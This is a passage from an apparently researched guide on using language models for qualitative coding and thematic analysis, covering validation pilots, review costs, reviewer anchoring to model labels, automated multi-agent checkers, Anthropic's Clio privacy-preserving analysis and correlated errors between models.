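The team therefore broke its 19 codes into 177 narrower questions. A search program found relevant passages for each question, and GPT-4o summarised them in three to five points, each with a quotation. Early trials showed that the model stuck too closely to any examples in a question, so the team asked those questions with and without the examples. The model also favoured good news, so the team added a matching question about problems and barriers.

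The researchers then compared this method with manual coding on six interviews, three from each of two centres, using four codes. They required the two analyses to differ no more than two researchers' analyses would. The method met this standard for finding and organising evidence, but not for replacing interpretation. When a centre's interviews contained little about a topic, such as remote work, the search still returned loosely related passages and the model treated them as relevant.

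Because of that result, researchers used the points in the full output to find quotations but did not rely heavily on the model's summaries. The full output contained about 30 points for each code at each centre.

A pilot this small usually reveals problems that occur all the time, such as the bias towards good news, but often misses occasional ones. If the model badly misread one interview in 20, six random interviews would include no such case 74% of the time. The pilot also left out 15 of the 19 codes and ten of the 12 centres, so it would have been worthwhile to check a few interviews from the other centres.

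### The time that checking takes

Labelling itself now costs very little. Asirvatham and colleagues estimate that rating 240 presidential speeches on ten qualities costs $3.46 with GPT-5 and about $2,600 with human raters paid $15 an hour. Most of the remaining cost is for the time people spend preparing and checking the work, and few studies measure that time.

Checking can use up much of the time a model saves. Suppose a model codes 150 short transcripts in 25 minutes instead of the 450 people would need, a saving of 94%. If people then check the model by coding 50 of the transcripts themselves, at three minutes each, they add 150 minutes and the saving falls to 61%.

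One way to limit this work is to check some categories more closely than others. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) tested 46 models on 150 synthetic transcripts about the needs of people in refugee camps. They recommend concentrating human checks on the categories where a mistake would do most harm, such as physical safety. This is sensible as long as some random checks cover the rest. Several of the researchers work for Kobo, whose data-collection platform includes AI coding.

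The health-services study timed a different task, in which researchers combined summaries from several centres. GPT-4o and o1 reduced the time by 30% for one researcher and 55% for another. These figures include the time researchers spent rewriting, so they are more realistic than a comparison of coding speed, but they come from two people and two topics.

For the interviews, the same study estimates that manual coding would have taken 93 working weeks, based on one researcher who spent 15 hours coding three interviews for four codes. The estimate is probably too high, since someone coding for all 19 codes would not need to start each transcript over for every code. The study doesn't give the total time spent writing the 177 questions, reviewing the output and returning to the transcripts, so it can't show how much time the model saved.

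Parkington and colleagues recorded about 110 hours for their human analysis and 40 for the work with GPT-4o. They spent 92 of the 110 hours reading all 99 transcripts and developing the codes, and only about ten applying them. A team that automates only applying the codes will therefore save little time. To save most of the 110 hours, it has to give up much of the reading through which people get to know the material.

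For the bus company, two people coding a sample of 400 answers at two minutes each would spend a total of about 27 hours, compared with 167 hours for one person to read all 5,000. If there were 50,000 answers, a sample of 400 would give almost the same margin of error, while reading everything would take one person 1,667 hours. If there were only 500, one person could read them all in 17 hours, which is less time than two people would spend coding the sample.

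## When reviewers accept the model's mistakes

A random sample can correct the model's counts because the people who code it do not see the model's labels. In most reviews, though, the reviewer sees an answer with the model's label attached, as reviewers did with the UK government's Consult tool, and changes the label if it looks wrong. Suppose a reviewer at the bus company finds "Driver pulled off before I sat down. I fell." under the theme "Reliability". They might leave it there for any of four reasons.

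| Cause | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The reviewer reads the answer with the model's label in mind, and the label seems reasonable. | People who see the label first choose it more often than people who don't, even when both read carefully. |
| Overreliance | The reviewer trusts the model and doesn't work out whether the label is right. | People accept plainly wrong labels that they would not have chosen when working alone. |
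| Fatigue | The reviewer's attention fades. | People catch fewer errors late in a session than early on, even when the answers come in random order. |
| No access to the source | The reviewer sees only a theme title, a summary or part of a quotation. | People catch the error once they can open the full answer. |

These causes need different remedies. A shorter session helps a tired reviewer but not one who never sees the answer. Lack of access is usually the easiest cause to fix. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which clickable sources discouraged people from accepting wrong suggestions, while the AI's explanations increased their trust in both right and wrong suggestions. A reviewer should therefore have the full answer on screen, even when the model gives a reason.

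Fatigue can be hard to tell from a change of mind. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) points out that some qualitative researchers see a gradual shift in how they apply a code as a sign of growing understanding. Asking the reviewer to recode a few early answers at the end of the session can help. If they prefer the later reading and can explain why, fatigue is probably not the cause.

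### The same texts with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how a model's suggestions change people's labels when a text has several plausible readings. They used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic, with a codebook of 20 labels written by community workers. Five crowdworkers labelled each quotation. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as a line of text, as the same text with a note that it came from AI, or as highlighted options in the interface. In total, 410 people took part, including those in repeat tests using Llama 3.1 70B and conversations from Boston.

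Without suggestions, a majority of the five readers applied only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When readers saw GPT-4's labels, this rose to between 81% and 87%, whether or not the note mentioned AI. The suggestions did not save time, as people averaged 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and did about as well as the others on questions testing their understanding of the task, which points to anchoring more than carelessness.

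GPT-4's suggestions also changed what an analyst would have reported. Without them, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated, with 4 quotations. With them, it had 19 and tied for second place.

The experiment can't show how many of those extra labels were wrong. With 20 labels to keep in mind, people working alone probably overlooked some that fitted, and the suggestions may have helped reviewers notice them. But if a team describes the assisted labels as human judgement, its readers won't know how much came from GPT-4.

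Specialists can also be influenced by a model's suggestions, though perhaps less easily than crowdworkers. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts analyse interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned themes to the paragraphs of two interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Their average agreement with the model (kappa) was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. One expert's agreement rose from 0.29 to 0.84 and another's only from 0.60 to 0.62, so the average is a poor guide to how much any one reviewer is influenced.

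These experts did work faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute compared with 96 without them. Highlighted passages may save more time in an hour-long interview than in a short quotation.

In an earlier stage of the same study, on theme generation, GPT-4 proposed 22 topics. Two experts who saw them spent most of their effort grouping or removing topics and ended with 12, while two who worked without them ended with 27. These totals exaggerate the difference because, when combining their lists, the assisted pair merged many topics and the unassisted pair kept every topic on either list. Before that, the assisted experts had 14 and 12 topics, and the unassisted experts had 14 and 21.

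The better evidence is the list of 20 topics that all four experts eventually agreed on, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One was "Policing and Surveillance", which the experts defended strongly. Another, "Civil Society Advocacy", covered 16% of the first set of interviews, so not all the topics the model missed were rare. The unassisted pair had considered these five topics important. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, some of the five might never have come up.

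### How reviewed labels inflate the model's score

Suppose a person working alone would place 20 of 100 bus-survey answers under "Access and safety". The model also places 20 there, but only 10 are the same answers. Its precision, recall and F1 against the person's choices are all 0.50.

Suppose the same person instead reviews the model's labels. They remove four of its ten wrong labels and accept the other six. They also add four of the ten answers it missed and overlook the other six, so the reviewed list again contains 20 answers.

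| Comparison | Answers in both lists | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the person working alone | 10 | 0.50 |
| The reviewed labels and the person working alone | 14 | 0.70 |
| The model and the reviewed labels | 16 | 0.80 |

The review raised the labels' F1 against an independent reader from 0.50 to 0.70. But if the company tests the model against the reviewed labels, it will report an F1 of 0.80 for the model instead of 0.50.

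Schroeder and colleagues found that showing reviewers a model's labels inflated its scores. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against people who had not seen its labels and 0.79 against people who had. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Agreement between reviewers also rises, because they are all looking at the same suggestions. The five readers unanimously applied 8% of GPT-4's labels when they could not see them and 38% when the interface highlighted them. A team that cites high agreement as proof of reliability should therefore say whether its reviewers had seen the model's labels.

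### Which errors people catch

Researchers need a task with right answers to measure how many mistakes people accept. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had planted the errors themselves. People caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to apply a definition to spot.

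This evidence comes from tasks that didn't involve interpreting interviews, but the pattern probably applies there too. A reviewer can spot a misquoted survey answer by comparing two lines of text, whereas noticing that a fall doesn't belong under "Reliability" requires thinking about what the theme means.

The 31% can't all be attributed to overreliance, because everyone in the experiment saw a supposed AI figure and some people would have misapplied the definition without one. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, included people who saw no suggestions. When the AI's label was wrong, crowdworkers who saw it were also wrong 76% of the time, and even the tutors, who had more expertise, were wrong 66% of the time. People without suggestions made significantly fewer errors on those questions.

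Beck and colleagues also tested what might make reviewers more careful. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did showing people three wrong figures at the start. People who were sceptical of AI did catch more errors. When participants had to type in a correction for each figure they rejected, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse.

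Even so, checking was much better than accepting everything. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would have been right 43% of the time. The participants were right about two thirds of the time.

Reviewers of interview codes also make substantial changes. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), three coders rewrote or rejected many of an AI tool's codes. One rejected "Professional (dis)engagement" because the participant was still committed to their work. Rejecting it seems to have been an improvement, since the code could have reversed the participant's meaning. However, the only standard for judging the change was the coders' own reading.

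Careful review is harder when there is a lot to check. For *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025) held a workshop where 25 experienced software engineering researchers, in five groups, wrote down what they expected to gain and lose by using models to code qualitative data and generate themes. The participants noted that models can produce a "massive number of codes", which adds to the work of review, and that people might "agree with the code without being analytical". One group suggested coding by hand and using the model only to generate themes.

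These were opinions from a 60-minute session, and nobody measured review time or errors. But the concern about volume seems reasonable. In the hospital study described earlier, Gemini produced 1,242 codes from 20 short interviews, and checking them at 20 seconds each would take almost seven hours.

It is less clear how quickly reviewers get worse at catching the model's mistakes. In the emissions experiment, the average time per table fell from 71 seconds for the first three tables to 48 for the rest. Fatigue or practice could explain the drop, and time was barely correlated with accuracy. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers are tiring should compare the errors they catch early and late, as well as their speed.

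### High agreement without independent coding

*DeTAILS* shows that acceptance of a model's suggestions is hard to interpret on its own. Eighteen qualitative researchers, a third of whom had less than a year's experience of thematic analysis, used the tool with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each analysed 30 Reddit discussions from a forum they had chosen. The tool suggested concepts, codes and themes, which participants could edit at every stage.

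The evaluation compared the model's suggestions with the participants' edited versions. The median F1 was 0.96 for initial coding, and every participant scored 1.00 for theme generation. For coding, the scoring gave partial credit when the original and edited text had similar meanings, so a code that a participant had rewritten could still score well.

These scores measure how little people changed the suggestions. A score of 1.00 could mean that the themes were excellent, that the suggestions had anchored the participants, or that they saw little reason to rework practice themes in a two-hour session. Nobody coded the discussions before seeing the suggestions, so the study can't separate these explanations. Acceptance can be much higher than independent agreement. In the New York experiment, people accepted more than 80% of labels when independent readers would have chosen only 40%.

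High acceptance is still informative, because it means the participants found few errors they thought worth correcting. Frequent rejections would have been a clear warning about the tool. But the number of corrections leaves out any errors the participants didn't notice.

The workload result has a similar gap, because nobody did the same task without the tool. Participants rated their workload at a low 26 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, which the abstract calls "reduced workload". They finished in about 33 minutes, but the researchers caution that this is not an established time saving. One participant said she would spend "probably a week" checking the results before using them in a study.

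Participants also reflected on the analysis, but mostly by asking whether the model was right. One agreed with a code but thought its quotation didn't fit. This is a useful check of the evidence, but reflexive thematic analysis requires self-examination, and checking someone else's codes gives researchers little reason to question their own. The 2025 version of *DeTAILS* reported that the tool "prompted reflexive engagement with AI outputs". The 2026 version concludes that the tool fell short of this deeper reflexivity. That conclusion fits the interviews better.

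### Keeping reviewers' judgement independent

The most direct remedy is to have people code before seeing any suggestions. Researchers already do this with text. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo had annotators judge what short sentences revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed. This kept the annotator's judgement independent while using the model to find cases people had overlooked. *TACT* (2026), a method for analysing responses in software engineering research, likewise has researchers form their own reading in a "blind pass" before seeing candidate codes.

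In *RITE* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, three people label each case blind, then see the automatic label and its rationale and say whether they agree. A team that does this with interviews can report independent agreement separately from approval given after seeing the automatic label.

None of these three projects was designed to compare blind coding with ordinary review, so the evidence that blind coding improves final decisions comes from other fields and is mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), making people commit to an answer first, or withholding information from them, reduces bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three similar measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find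 the most effective measures frustrating.

Blind coding is worthwhile even if it doesn't change the final decision, because it records the reviewer's judgment before they see the model's label. If a reviewer codes an answer as "injury", then switches after seeing that the model chose "late running", the team can see the change. The team can also test the model against the reviewers' original labels. For a large survey, coding a random sample blind is enough.

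Planting known errors measures how many mistakes reviewers catch. This method is also borrowed, mainly from tasks with clear right answers. Suppose the bus company adds 20 wrong labels to a batch and its reviewers catch 12, or 60%. They also correct 90 of the model's own errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the batch contained about 150, and about 60 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%, which would leave between 25 and 140 errors. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and the company must remove them before it counts the labels.

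Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewers on them. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. People may also miss deletions, since a missing label gives them nothing to look at. The bus company could remove some correct labels as well as adding wrong ones, and delete a theme from the longlist to see whether anyone asks for it.

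Reviewers might be less likely to accept a set of themes uncritically if they are shown two competing sets. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) does this with historical documents, giving human judges two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found in experiments that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Schroeder and colleagues suggest offering alternatives for subjective labelling but did not test the idea. If only one set includes "Access and safety", a reviewer has an obvious reason to read the original answers, but the comparison won't help if both sets omit it.

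Hiding the model's confidence is harder to justify. The studies of subjective labelling above did not test it, and evidence from other tasks favours showing confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), 120 people reviewed a model's labels on driving images, and colour cues for uncertainty drew their attention to the labels most in need of correction. Such cues depend on the model being less confident when it is wrong. If it confidently mislabels a fall as "Reliability", the cue will direct the reviewer to other labels. A sensible compromise is to hide confidence during blind coding and show it afterwards.

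Interfaces should also avoid making acceptance the easiest choice. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, requires reviewers to select a label instead of approving or rejecting the model's. Agreeing then takes about as much work as disagreeing, which the emissions experiment suggests could matter. But reviewers still see the model's label first, so this requirement addresses careless approval more than anchoring.

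Qualitative coding has long used two independent reviewers, although the effect of this practice on anchoring to a model is untested. The reviewers must work without seeing the model's labels or each other's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests that, in text labelling, a second reader matters most where models disagree. Experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where models largely agreed, but only 60% where models disagreed. The bus company could send a second reviewer every answer on which two models disagree and a random sample of the rest.

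## Replacing human checks with automated ones

A team may gain little by paying reviewers if they accept many of a model's mistakes. Some developers have built systems in which other models do the checking and no person reads anything produced between the raw inputs and the finished themes.

### The case for leaving people out

In their review of 56 studies, Yi and colleagues estimate that thematic analysis of health-care interviews in the United States takes 6.1 million hours a year and costs about $305 million. Reading is the slowest step. In *Auto-TA*, Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) question the value of using a language model if someone still has to read the whole transcript.

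Automation could also make the work more consistent, because a team can save a pipeline's prompts and settings and run it again on next year's answers, while human reviewers may tire or leave their jobs. In *Thematic-LM*, a slide presentation about the system of the same name, Morrison adds that a person who revises a model's codes can introduce their own biases.

Some collections are too large for people to read. Reading a million chatbot conversations at two minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, or roughly 17 years of full-time work. Other material should have no human readers because the people who wrote it expected privacy.

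These are good reasons to automate when the alternative is no analysis, but they don't show whether a system without people can find its own errors.

### Agents that code, merge and criticise

Most of these systems divide the work between agents. Each agent is a language model with its own prompt and task, and it passes its output to other agents. All the agents in a system may run on the same model.

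In Thematic-LM, which Tingrui Qiao and three colleagues presented in 2025, coder agents with different identities label the text. Other agents merge the labels and update a shared codebook. Auto-TA adds a critic. It uses GPT-4o for every agent and works as follows:

1. Four coder agents, each with a role such as surgeon or layperson, read the same passage of up to 1,500 words and write codes.
2. Theme agents pool the codes and group them into preliminary themes.
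3. A feedback agent scores the themes and proposes adding, splitting, combining or deleting some of them.
4. The system applies these edits by fixed rules. For example, a low score for support in the data triggers a new theme.
5. It repeats the scoring and editing until the scores barely change or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

This takes less than ten minutes for a 10,000-word transcript. Yi and colleagues also designed an optional stage that trains the theme agents on people's ratings, but had not finished building it.

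*TAMA* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, describes a similar system that keeps a person involved. GPT-4o agents generate, evaluate and refine the themes, but a cardiac expert sets the goals, defines what a good theme is and decides when to stop. The expert doesn't code the transcripts, so this takes far less human time than approving every code.

### What the systems scored

Both teams used the same nine focus groups, in which 42 parents discussed their children's rare heart condition. Human analysts had already produced 12 themes from these discussions.

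Yi and colleagues scored Auto-TA's themes for "credibility". An evaluator agent checked whether each theme fitted its quotations, and the score was

$$\text{credibility} = \frac{\text{coded quotations that support at least one theme}}{\text{all coded quotations}} \times 100$$

They also measured cosine similarity to the human themes.

| Role given to the agents | Credibility | Similarity to human themes |
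|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 0.132 |
| Cardiac surgeon | 98 | 0.115 |
| Qualitative researcher | 98 | 0.107 |
| Medical doctor | 97 | 0.112 |
| Psychologist | 94 | 0.121 |

Judged by credibility alone, assigning a role was a clear improvement. But every role moved the themes slightly further from the human ones, and Yi and colleagues conclude the opposite, that roles improved the match. Both the gain in credibility and the shift away from the human themes are uncertain, because scores varied widely between transcripts. The human themes also aren't the only valid ones. Yi and colleagues cite a cardiac expert who estimates that about two thirds of themes are obvious to any analyst and the rest depend on who does the analysis.

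The credibility score also rewards vague themes. In the bus survey, the theme "Passengers want a better service" could cover nearly every complaint and score close to 100. An evaluator agent would be unlikely to flag it, because it presumably applies even to the passenger who fell.

Something similar may have happened with the focus groups. Auto-TA's theme about seeking reassurance and clear communication from medical professionals was among the two closest matches for four of the 12 human themes. Those four included "Being heard and taken seriously by clinicians" and "Partnership with the care team", and a hospital could fail at both even if it communicated clearly with parents.

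The results are also less consistent than the case for automation suggests. Yi and colleagues ran the analysis ten times on each transcript at a temperature of 0. The themes from different runs had an average word overlap of only about 0.40, where 1 means they share all their words and word pairs. Some of the difference is probably rewording, but a team comparing this year's themes with last year's would have to work out how much.

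To test TAMA, Xu and colleagues counted a human theme as found if a model theme was similar enough to it. The share found rose from 83% to 92%, or from ten to 11 of the 12 human themes, after the agents had evaluated and refined their themes. Xu and colleagues put the time at under ten minutes, compared with 30 hours by hand, but the ten-minute figure seems to leave out the expert's time.

The two papers use different measures, so they can't show what Auto-TA lost by leaving out the expert. Even cosine similarity scores are hard to compare across studies, because different programs turn the same text into different vectors. For example, *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* reports a similarity of about 0.49 to experts' themes on two sets of interviews about children's heart disease. That score is much higher than Auto-TA's 0.13, but it may not mean the themes were better.

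*Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) makes a fairer comparison between systems. Its automated system refines a codebook over several rounds and records where each code came from. Compared with six other methods, the system had the best overall quality score on four of five collections of text. The gains from refinement came mainly from codes that applied across more of the material and were more evenly distributed. These properties are useful in a codebook for counting, but a code for a single, specific problem, such as one broken wheelchair ramp, would have neither.

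Blind review by people is a better test. In *Comparing a Human’s and a Multi-Agent System’s Thematic Analysis* (2025), experts reviewed one analysis by specialists and one by agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found them highly consistent. This is encouraging, but it is only one pair of analyses. In *Automating Thematic Analysis with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Simon and Balzan (2025) also report codes and themes of human quality without supervision, but with differences in code complexity and theme depth.

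### Models as judges of themes

Xu and colleagues originally planned to let a model decide when TAMA's themes were good enough. The evaluation agent rated them from 1 to 5, and refinement was supposed to stop once the average over ten ratings passed 4.5. The ratings stayed at about 4 no matter how many rounds the agents completed, and the agents kept adding less important themes, such as concerns about insurance, which parents had rarely mentioned. Xu and colleagues then had the cardiac expert decide instead.

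Whether a theme about insurance is a mistake depends on what the hospital will do with the themes. It might be useful for finding unknown concerns but not for choosing top priorities, so a general coverage score isn't enough to judge it. The model's own criteria were also too broad. Until the expert supplied definitions, its evaluations focused on whether themes were distinct and neglected whether they covered the material.

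This is only one team's experience with GPT-4o. No published study seems to have measured how closely late-2026 models' ratings of themes match people's. The nearest equivalent is the judge model for opinion summaries described earlier. Building a similar judge for themes would first require a large set of human ratings.

### Conversations that nobody should read

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the best-documented system for analysing private text. It built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. According to an update on Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

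1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. A program turns the answers into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few users.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description.
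5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects to specific ones.

With Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this cost about $49 for 100,000 conversations. An audit based on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final clusters.

The third step protects people by removing rare topics. If one passenger had told a chatbot about a broken wheelchair ramp, the system would discard the report or absorb it into a larger cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, even ones that could have serious consequences. Better models will not remove this conflict between protecting privacy and finding rare concerns, because a concern that only one person raised can help identify that person.

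To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations in several languages. They started with broad categories, divided these into narrower ones and generated conversations for each. Clio then reconstructed the broad categories without seeing them and placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This is good evidence that the clustering works on clear topics. But synthetic data contains only the themes its makers put in, so the test could not show whether Clio would find a theme they hadn't thought of. Real conversations are also less tidy. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of those on Claude.ai cover several topics, yet the system assigns each to a single cluster. In the bus survey, answer 8 would be filed under one theme even though it is about both fares and evening buses.

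Tamkin and colleagues also checked each stage by hand and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. That check covered topics, not judgements about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

### The human labels behind the classifiers

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports how often people agreed with Claude's labels in a later study of people who turn to Claude for emotional support. Three people labelled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements, and then labelled 100 independently. They agreed with Claude on 94% of decisions about whether a conversation was a request for written content, 90% about whether Claude had pushed back, and 84% about the type of conversation.

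People read some conversations, all from users who had agreed to share data with Anthropic, for example by sending feedback. This is a sensible way to check private material, but people who report bugs may have different conversations from everyone else. The figures are also simple percentages, with no correction for chance. Even the raters found it hard to agree with each other on exact topics, because users moved between subjects such as a difficult colleague, a career plan and burnout, so Anthropic allowed several labels per conversation.

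To check whether its six categories missed anything, Anthropic had Claude identify emotionally significant conversations in a sample of about 116,000. Of the conversations Claude identified, 86% were in at least one category. Anthropic then used Clio to look at the rest, which often involved medical information, dreams or poetry that Anthropic had meant to exclude. Examining whatever falls outside the categories is a good idea. But Claude made both judgements, so both could miss a type of distress that it didn't recognise.

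### What outside researchers found in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool, each using about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) summarises their early results. A Stanford group reported that more than half of conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. An Oxford group found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found signs that newer models save programmers more time.

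The evidence for these results is uneven. METR compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. The Oxford result is harder to interpret because Claude judged both its own warmth and the user's mood from the same conversation. It may overrate both when the exchange is friendly, which would create or exaggerate the link between them.

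The wording of the questions also caused problems. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. Nobody could read those conversations, so the errors were hard to catch.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several of these errors. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them unless it can answer "nothing notable". Descriptions can also exaggerate, for example by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure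 how common something is, and open-ended clusters only to understand what those categories contain.

The process wasn't fully automatic either. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it, and removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading clusters. People can notice a strange result without seeing the conversations, but they will probably miss one that is wrong but plausible. A hospital with confidential interviews could ask a random sample of patients to let a researcher read theirs. Those who agreed might differ from the rest, but the hospital would have some original interviews to check.

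The privacy protections worked better. A team at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed, though it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster, which will make rare concerns even harder to find.

### When the checker shares the mistake

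Using one model to check another helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models.

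Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. Suppose two models accept wrong labels at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same wrong label is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 10% of wrong labels and their errors are unrelated, both will accept 1% of the wrong labels. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept about 4.2%. The second model is still worth having because it catches more than half of the first one's errors, but about four times as many wrong labels get through as would if the errors were unrelated.

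A common remedy is to pair models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on factual claims. Pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when they measured what the models' internal activity indicated about each claim. In the example above, that would reduce the share of wrong labels that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. In the experiment, that share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. A more accurate checker may therefore help more than one from another company.

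Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. Giving one model several roles probably adds even less. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) reports that, in qualitative coding, agents' personas affected how they reached agreement but did little to improve accuracy.

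These measurements mostly concern questions with right answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often current models overlook the same theme, and the overlap could be different for themes. In the study described earlier, four models that read comments on food-assistance rules usually named different main arguments. A second model may therefore be quite good at suggesting themes that the first one missed. It is less useful for confirming that a list is complete, because both models can miss the same concern.

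Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without human labels, by giving both models a claim and its opposite. The bus company could ask whether an answer complains about safety and, separately, whether it contains no complaint about safety. If both models answer yes to both questions, each has certainly made a mistake. But if both classify "Driver pulled off before I sat down. I fell." as being about the timetable and containing no complaint about safety, their outputs are consistent and the check misses the error.

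Text searches for quotations and counts of IDs don't share a language model's blind spots, but neither can show whether a theme is missing.

A team can test whether a system misses themes by planting comments of its own. The bus company could ask drivers and disabled passengers to write ten realistic complaints about problems not mentioned in the prompt, mix them into 5,000 real answers, and remove them after checking which ones reach the longlist. Awkward wording and realistic frequencies make this a harder test than thousands of tidy synthetic conversations. If the system lost eight of the ten, the company would know not to rely on it for rare concerns. Keeping all ten would be reassuring, but the system could still be losing up to about 26% of complaints like these, and the test would not cover problems that none of the writers had thought of.

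## Choosing, wording and disclosing the published themes

Suppose every check on the bus survey has gone well. People approved the longlist, a program traced every quotation, and a blind sample corrected the counts. The company now has 20 themes and room for four in its press release. Someone has to decide which four to include, how to name and order them, and which respondents to quote under each. These choices can change what readers learn even if every statement in the release is true.

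### Nine hopes from 80,508 interviews

Anthropic's study of what its users want from AI shows how many such choices go into a published synthesis. In December 2025 the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people for about 10 to 15 minutes. According to Anthropic, Claude drafts the interview guide, researchers revise it, and Claude then adapts its follow-up questions to each person's answers.

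Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, covers 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. According to the essay *Compacting*, which quotes the study's appendix, Anthropic interviewed 112,846 people and excluded about 32,000 of them as "spammy, unserious, or extremely minimal". Removing spam is sensible, but people who give very short answers may care less about AI, so excluding them could have made Claude's users look more engaged than they are.

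A clustering program grouped the answers, and Anthropic based its categories on those clusters. Claude then assigned each person one main hope. The article also sorts the nine hopes into four broader groups and gives their approximate sizes. The totals below are sums of the individual shares.

| Main hope | Share of people | Broader group | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life management | 13.5% | Making room for life | 34.3% |
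| Time freedom | 11.1% | Making room for life | |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Making room for life | |
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Doing better work | 27.5% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Doing better work | |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Becoming someone better | 22.1% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Becoming someone better | |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Making something or fixing the world | 15.0% |
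| Creative expression | 5.6% | Making something or fixing the world | |

With nine themes, the most common hope is to do better at work, but with four it is to have more time, money and mental energy for the rest of life, and a newspaper could base a headline on either result.

Splitting a theme can have the opposite effect. Personal transformation ranks second of the nine themes but covers everything from mental health to romantic connection with an AI. Its largest part, using AI as a thinking partner, makes up 24% of the category, or about 3.3% of all interviewees. As a separate theme, it would rank below creative expression.

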